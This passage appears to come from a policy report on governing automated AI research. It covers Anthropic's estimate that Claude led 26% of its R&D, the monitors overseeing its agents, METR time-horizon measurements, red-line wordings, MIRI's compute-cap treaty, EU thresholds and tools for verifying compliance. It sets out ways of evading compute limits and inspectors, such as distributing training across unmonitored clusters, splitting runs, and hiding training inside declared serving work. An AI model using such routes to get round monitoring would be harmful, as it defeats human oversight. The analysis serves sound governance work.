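A second measure estimates how much of the work AI leads. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

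IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the tasks with full autonomy but was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work.

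The rise since February is too steep for a few wrong ratings to explain, but the 26% figure is uncertain. Claude was both the subject and the judge, and the figure counts tasks without weighting them by their importance to research. Surveying staff instead might not help. METR warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, that surveys of this kind rarely get well-calibrated answers. A company's incentives could also bias the figure, since it may want a high one when selling shares and would want a low one when facing a ban. Anthropic says it will embed outside evaluators to monitor such numbers.

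Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. If people had to approve every decision, at five seconds each, a month's decisions would require nearly 9,000 full-time staff. Any human approval requirement therefore has to apply to something much larger than a single action, and the company will usually decide how large.

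### Why measurement is getting harder

Outside evaluators have tried to measure what models can do without relying on companies' own accounts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates models' time horizons on tasks that mostly involve software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest would pass 40 hours, a full working week, in about two months.

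Somebody has to time people on these tasks, which is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling this fast, models would outgrow those tasks within months.

The trend is also more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27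 hours could then really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the scale is uneven. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Research also involves judgement, which is hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects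 trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also judged existing evidence insufficient to measure how far companies have automated AI research.

Much of the best evidence is inside the companies. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Based on public models alone, one could argue that the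 pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

### Three wordings, three answers

Anthropic is the best-documented case for testing whether anyone has crossed the line. The UK bill is not law and the Beijing statement is not binding, so any answer under either of them is hypothetical.

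| Wording | Does human approval make a difference? | Had Anthropic crossed it by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Only if the system could not go on without it | Probably not |
| UK draft | Yes, if a person gives it before each material stage | Possibly, for the work that Claude leads |
| Anthropic's own threshold | No | Probably, or very nearly |

The Beijing line concerns ability, so the test is how far Claude would get without approval or help from Anthropic's staff, regardless of whether they approved its actual work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". On that evidence, AI has not crossed the line. But the scientists set no minimum for "improve", and if a tiny gain counts, a model may have crossed the line as soon as it could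 tune one training setting unaided.

"Approval" could also mean human control over access to computers. Under that reading, a model of any ability would comply as long as it could not start a training run until somebody unlocked the computers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the line in its introduction as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval", leaving out both ability and assistance. Under that version, a laboratory could automate all of its research without crossing the line, as long as a person signed off.

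A prosecutor using the UK draft would start with the 26% of the work that Claude led. Supervising a task is different from approving its methods beforehand, but Anthropic could reply that its staff approved the plans. Its index could not settle the matter because it rates who does the work, not who approved what or when. The court would also have to decide whether 26% is "a substantial extent" and whether the company intended its systems to work without approval. A company's stated plans could be evidence of intent. According to Field and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described a plan to build automated researchers that improve AI further. He also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which is consistent with that plan because the call's example on self-improvement exempts anything a human has explicitly authorised.

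Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" does not depend on human approval, so the company could cross it even if people approved every step. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions, which date from July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

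Since then, the argument has been about whether AI has made Anthropic's research twice as fast. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that it had not yet done so. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

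She is probably right, given METR's central estimate of a doubling and the word "plausibly". A determined critic could object that if AI caused only 80% of a doubling, it alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8.

That doubling would not necessarily breach either the Beijing or the UK wording. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for a similar gap. The report's argument about full automation didn't account for the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. A rule requiring human approval protects human control over the research but doesn't limit its speed, and people who approve twice as many plans in the same time will know less about each one.

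### What AI researchers think of such a line

Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to be interviewed and spoke to 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided over whether a red line would help. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and often brought it up without being asked.

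The sample is small and not random. Ten participants came through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations, and the researchers used Claude to classify each person's position for the paper's charts. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which could mean anything from an inspection to a ban, so some of the disagreement may have been about the response rather than the line.

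Participants objected that nobody can say exactly what self-improvement is. One pointed out that even a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, makes software run better. An employee of a frontier company thought getting people to verify that they were following the rules would be "a nightmare", and some participants feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, which would worsen the separate problem of how inspectors could check limits on research.

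One participant objected that a line set too early could handicap useful work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. That objection has held up well. The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A 10% limit would have seemed remote to a legislature debating it in February, and the company would have passed 10% before most bills get through a committee. Another participant predicted that society might reach such a threshold and find it "not that big of a deal". METR's view of the July models supports that prediction so far, since METR thought they might have crossed a threshold while the risk of catastrophe was still low. Being crossed at low risk is not necessarily a fault in a threshold meant as an early warning, since a warning has to come before the danger.

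### Whether a concrete line drifts from the danger

The red line is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, until it no longer needs people. Participant 24, a forecaster at a non-profit, made the sharpest objection, which was that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion. Events since the interviews make it possible to test this objection.

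Two possible red lines would already have given false alarms, at least if the danger is research that runs without people. If a law had drawn the line at AI writing 90% of a company's code, Anthropic would have crossed it in September, while people still directed the research. Models would also have crossed a line at a 24-hour time horizon by now, though they had not designed a single evaluation that METR's staff could use.

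A system can also be dangerous without crossing a concrete line. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders have. Evaluators with an ordinary computing budget could measure a horizon below the legal limit, while thousands of copies working together inside the company could do much more. Anthropic's threshold tracks the danger more closely because it is about the pace of progress itself, but it is also the least concrete of the three, and it led to months of argument over whether a figure of 1.97 counted as below two. Participant 24's view seems to be right for all three thresholds.

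A former employee of a frontier company gave the best reply, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows what can happen under a less simple rule. In August the company could tell the public that it had "not yet" crossed the threshold while privately considering it plausible that it had. Outsiders learned this only in November, from evaluators who could not publish most of their evidence. The company would have had much less room to argue about the share of its code written by AI, which it had already published.

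Even crude limits can be disputed. A company just over a 24-hour limit would argue that METR's testers were unusually slow, and an error factor of 2.3 would give it ample grounds. The law would have to specify the tasks, the examiner and the human completion times in advance, and lawmakers would have to accept that the result will sometimes be wrong. Errors are easier to accept if crossing the limit leads to an inspection rather than a shutdown, because a false alarm then disrupts the company for some weeks. Crossing the limit could also bring into force a ban on unapproved research, provided that the law specifies how long each approval lasts and what the approver must have read.

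## Limiting computing power in place of the outcome

All the limits discussed so far require someone to judge what an AI system can do, or how much of the research it performs. The main alternative is to limit the computing power used for training, which a developer can estimate before a run starts. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wrote the most detailed proposal of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power that no state could exceed.

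MIRI's researchers would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. But their paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can know what a model can do until after it is trained, and that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

### The numbers in the draft

The draft agreement sets four limits:

- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP: nobody may train a model with more than this.
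- 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP: nobody may use more than this in a run that trains an existing model further.
- 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP: anyone planning a larger run must first disclose the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- 16 H100-equivalents: any larger cluster of chips must be at a declared and monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip made for AI data centres.)

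The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it hardly relies on the definition. If somebody exceeds the computing limits without permission, the parties "shall" assume that the aim was to create a superintelligence. An inspector therefore only has to count operations, whereas a prosecutor under the British bill would have to argue about what a system might do to the police. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, is cited as a precedent for using a numerical limit to settle such arguments.

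MIRI chose 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without knowing how much computation a superintelligence would take, and it thinks nobody knows. The figure is slightly below what developers had used for models near the frontier in August 2025. MIRI did not consider those models dangerous enough to matter for this purpose. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using them, partly because the developers of many had published the weights and nobody could recall them. MIRI calls the limit "a gamble" that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP will not be enough for a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many start-ups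 as well as the largest companies.

MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. It would still cover most language models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate that eight widely used models each took more than seven times that much computation to train, though most have between one and four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

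The limit of 16 chips is a compromise between preventing secret training and protecting privacy. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. The authors think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but it would let people train larger models secretly.

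### What 16 chips can do

The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the European Commission uses the same figure in a worked example. That is close to 10<sup>15</sup>. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they do useful work 40% of the time. The calculation is then:

16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second

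10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

The paper's own figures, 7.3 days and two years, assume 50% use and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast on this chip. A developer could not use lower precision to make a run look smaller, because the draft counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total.

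The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the monitoring threshold within weeks, but would need years to reach the banned level. Ten such clusters working together could reach it in six months if exchanging data caused no delay. This would be illegal, because the draft treats linked clusters as one, but someone would have to detect the link. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists such distributed training among the main ways around a computing limit. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A lower maximum size would subject more people's computers to inspection.

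### Why the authors also restrict research

As Finke pointed out, better data and algorithms would keep improving models below a fixed cap. The draft's authors assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. To hold ability constant, the limit would have to fall just as fast. After three years it would be:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>

It would reach 10<sup>22</sup> after about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3). By then, someone with 16 chips could, in about 18 days and without telling anyone, train a model as capable as one the agreement originally banned.

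The limit on clusters would have to shrink too, from 16 chips to a fifth of one chip after four years. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a fifth of one has the capacity of at most about two home computers. The *Summary* says that monitoring home computers would probably be impossible and that trying to do so would be wrong.

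Lowering the limits would also be politically difficult. The head of the agreement's technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of an executive council on which the United States and China each have a veto. If the limits had to fall every year, the two rivals would have to agree to each reduction.

The draft is therefore meant to stop the progress that would make reductions necessary. The concern is both the steady improvement described above and sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and another invention like it might come with little warning. Another concern is that some approach other than today's deep learning could succeed with far fewer chips, so that a limit on training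 computation would hardly matter.

Under the draft, governments would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities. The authors accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they would rather not do it.

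This part of the agreement is much harder to measure than the rest. It covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI", and a chemist who finds a way to train a drug-discovery model on half the usual data may have found a way to train every model on half the data. Somebody would have to judge whether that advance is material, much as a British court would have to judge a "material improvement" in hacking. The limit on computation can be a simple number only because this vaguer rule restricts research that could make the limit ineffective.

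### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, and most later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's own later analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates how quickly the computing power needed to match an already achieved ability falls. Its highest estimate is the 60-fold in the title, the median of its trend lines is 16-fold, and its forecast for the next year is about 20-fold.

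*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources for a lower rate of three- or fourfold a year: an earlier Epoch AI estimate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study that allowed for falling hardware prices.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit after three years that holds ability constant | Time until the limit reaches 10<sup>22</sup> |
|---|---|---|
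| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.1 years |

The draft is now about a year old. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a developer can now do with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP what took about 10<sup>25</sup> when the draft was published. The draft sets a cautious limit, partly to allow for an expected delay of one or two years before any agreement takes effect. But at that rate, tenfold a year, a two-year delay has the same effect as raising the limit to 10<sup>26</sup>. MIRI's May 2026 summary kept all the original thresholds.

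All of these rates are uncertain. Researchers usually estimate them by finding a newer model that matches an older one with less computation, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did to check its main results. There are few such pairs, and some give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. At that rate, the computation needed for the same performance would fall about 240-million-fold in a year. Developers also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress.

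Some of the measured progress in algorithms may also depend on computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested past inventions in small training runs. At performance levels that take a transformer about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, all of them together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold over an older design, whereas an earlier estimate for the whole decade was 22,000-fold. Most of the larger gain came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size with the amount of data, two changes that help more as runs get bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that algorithms would have seemed to improve much less if developers had not kept adding computation.

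That would help a limit on computation, because the limit would slow the progress that erodes it. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI's author also suspects that much recent progress came from better data, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. A limit on computation would not stop developers from collecting better data. The rate may turn out to be threefold a year, but drafters should write a treaty that would still work if it were tenfold. The treaty could lower the limit on a fixed schedule unless both powers agree to keep it unchanged.

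### Abilities that the count misses

Training computation is also a poor guide when a model gains ability in some other way, such as by using more computation for inference, which means running the finished model. For instance, a model that writes a working attack program on 1% of its attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, without further training. Repeated attempts work best when success is easy to recognise, as it is with an attack program.

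*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass may take only 10<sup>24</sup>, the draft's limit, if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly. None of the existing computing thresholds it reviewed attaches any duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference in any measure of performance. A regulator would find this difficult because a training run has a definite end, but customers may use a model for years and for thousands of purposes.

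Barnett replies that if dangerous results take enormous amounts of inference, perhaps only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. But a small, unmonitored cluster could still hold one of the best models with downloadable weights. By his figures these models take up about one terabyte, and the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory.

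The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption now looks out of date, given how much METR thinks AI has sped up Anthropic's work. Barnett considers a model dangerous if it can substantially help to build a catastrophically dangerous successor, since it could discover better algorithms through inference alone. Deleting such a model would not reassure a rival, who could never be sure that every copy was gone. An agreement signed today might therefore have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, which the draft was meant to avoid.

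Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's post gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Under the draft, a new distilled model could use up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, however much the larger model had used. Distillation reproduces existing abilities with less computation, but it does not normally make the small model more capable than the larger one. It is therefore a smaller problem for a ban on superintelligence, which does not exist yet, than for a rule against helping people make biological weapons, where a distilled copy of a dangerous model would be just as harmful as the original.

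Fine-tuning an existing model also takes little computation, typically less than 1% of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 1% is 10<sup>23</sup>, which is the draft's limit, so most ordinary fine-tuning of such a model would remain legal. The draft also applies the limit to each run separately, so a developer might try to stay legal by splitting one large run into several. Counting all the training a model has ever received toward the limit would close that gap.

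### Harmless large models and dangerous small ones

Critics object that a computing limit covers harmless models. The Commission's guidelines describe hypothetical models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to play chess, forecast the weather, transcribe speech or repair damaged photographs. Under EU law, none of them is a general-purpose model if it can do only its one task well. The draft would ban them all if their training used slightly more computation.

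MIRI answers that the technical body could grant exceptions, for instance for self-driving cars and medical technology. That brings back some of the judgement that the numerical limit was supposed to replace, because an official must decide which projects are safe, and either the United States or China could overrule the decision. The judgement should be fairly easy for a weather model, whose data and outputs are all about weather, but harder for a medical model that was also trained on most of the internet.

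The opposite complaint is that small models can be dangerous. A common estimate, which the Commission also uses, is that training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of data. A model with 9 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens would then take:

6 × (9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (18 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

That is just under the ban, and in Anthropic's replication experiments a model with that many parameters could already do one of the steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computation and danger is uncertain and keeps changing.

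MIRI accepts that the computation used to train a model only roughly predicts its abilities. It replies that the relationship would be steadier if research restrictions kept algorithms and data from changing, and that developers can measure computation before training, when they cannot yet test the model. This argument works well for a ban on superintelligence if the first such system takes a very large training run, as most developers trying to build one expect. It is weaker for the Beijing statement's red lines on self-replication and weapons, because smaller models may cross them and inspectors would still have to test those models one by one.

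### The European Union's presumption

The EU uses the same proxy for a milder purpose. Under the AI Act, a provider may still sell a model that crosses the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but it takes on extra duties. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

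| Training computation | MIRI's draft agreement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10<sup>22</sup> | Needs approval in advance | No duties based on this figure |
| Over 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned if it is further training of an existing model | Suggests that a language model is general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties |
| Over 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | No further change |
| Over 10<sup>25</sup> | Banned | Presumed to pose systemic risk, with extra safety duties |

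A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is far less capable than the most advanced ones, although it cannot rely on the model's safeguards to do so. The Commission can also place a model in the stricter class even if training it took less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The EU can therefore correct errors in both directions, and a company whose model is wrongly placed in the stricter class has to do some testing and paperwork in the meantime. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for harmless large models, but officials can block a dangerous small one only by lowering the threshold or by stopping its training while they are monitoring it.

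The EU's threshold is nevertheless outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the figure to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but the text on its *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still has 10<sup>25</sup>.

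The European complaint is that a fixed threshold covers too many models as companies spend more on training, when the EU wants to single out only the most advanced. MIRI's limit, which is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, raises roughly the opposite worry, because a fixed number permits too much as algorithms improve. Drafters who borrow a figure from another law should check what purpose it served. Sanders and Casar's proposed pause uses the EU's figure, which the EU did not choose as the point at which training should stop.

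The two texts also treat modified models differently. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much computation was used for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 33 times MIRI's limit on further training.

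Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules by evaluating models, restricting market access and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission can accept estimates from providers that are wrong by up to 30%, because crossing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is not itself an offence. The same tolerance would cause problems under a ban, because a company that honestly planned a run of 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could use almost 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and MIRI's draft would require governments to assume that it had been trying to build a superintelligence.

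## Verifying compliance and responding to violations

The European Commission can accept a company's own estimate of its training computation, but rival governments such as the United States and China would need a way to check each other's compliance if they agreed to stop training larger models. Some commitments are much easier to check than others.

### Four claims an inspector might check

The existence of a large computing site is the easiest claim to check, because intelligence agencies can already find the biggest ones. To find the others, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory and later check that they are still where their owners declared them to be.

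It is harder to tell whether a site is training a model or serving one to customers, because the same chips do both. Scher and Thiergart's most promising proposal is to limit the data that can pass in and out of a group of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that serve a chatbot mostly send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast links between them and a very slow link to everything else could run a chatbot for customers but could not usefully join a big training run. Inspectors could set this up with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code.

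If a government claims that it tested a model, the other side also has to know that the tested model is the one in use. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. An inspector could use it to confirm that the weights in the test match the weights in the product. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

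No inspection can confirm that a forbidden ability is absent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats a model's test results only as a reason to investigate further. Even if a government proves that its model scored below 20% on an agreed test, it cannot prove that the model is safe.

### The inspectors' tools

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. Every owner of a large cluster would declare what it is used for, in a form that protects trade secrets. Inspectors would check that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work is legal, that declared sites do no other work, and that there are no undeclared sites. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation at three of them and a 20% chance at the fourth, a cheat who knew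 this would target the fourth and have a 20% chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>). The table also includes chip tracking and inspections, which support several of the layers.

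| Mechanism | What it can show | How ready it is | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where chips are and who owns them | Feasible for new chips; existing ones are harder to locate | Reveals sites and owners, but not what the chips do |
| On-site inspections | How many chips a site holds, and whether any have left | Could start immediately | Lets foreign inspectors into data centres |
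| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced a model or an answer | Basic versions exist, but they have a poor security record | Low if the chips are secure |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fit the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Each side must vet the devices for hidden spying functions |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running of work | Whether declared results are genuine and account for all the computing done | Analysis methods are unfinished | Model, data and code must go to a jointly secured computer |
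| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Ready | Low if reports are private and narrow |
| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' accounts | Ready | Staff may give away unrelated secrets |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, even without cooperation | In use | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Inspectors can spot-check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves its model at intervals during training, and inspectors re-run randomly chosen segments to see whether they get roughly the same result. Suppose a company divides a run into 1,000 segments and misreports 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60 at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one misreported segment (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>), using 6% of the original computation. This assumes that repeating a misreported segment exposes it, and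 Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need better tests for detecting such mismatches.

Someone would first have to build an inspection facility. The inspecting side would supply and run the computers, while the developer's side would guard the building and let out only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". The developer would not have to hand its model to a rival, and neither side would have to trust the other's equipment or guards.

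Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view but are the hardest to trust. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and taps can be added to existing chips, though an accurate system might need one for every chip.

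Some of this work now uses real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including some in which training is hidden inside work declared as serving. The recordings come from one chip on a test bench, so the method is still far from being demonstrated in a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers a whole cluster by monitoring its connection to the outside world instead of every server in it.

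Researchers are cautiously hopeful about when such tools will be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years of serious effort, if they install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides have checked. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the mechanisms they review need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A treaty signed next year would therefore depend mainly on inspectors visiting buildings and counting hardware. Export controls offer some experience with verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video tours of data centres, in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established and moderately effective.

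Baker and colleagues' plan covers only computations that use thousands of chips for several months. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 3,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is the EU's threshold, and ten times the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training. The plan is the best-developed one for verification, but it would therefore miss the smallest training runs banned under MIRI's draft, the best-developed treaty.

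Witnesses are the cheapest way to detect violations, but their value depends on how many there are. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 200 people who knew of a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 people knew.

### Which limits on research can be checked

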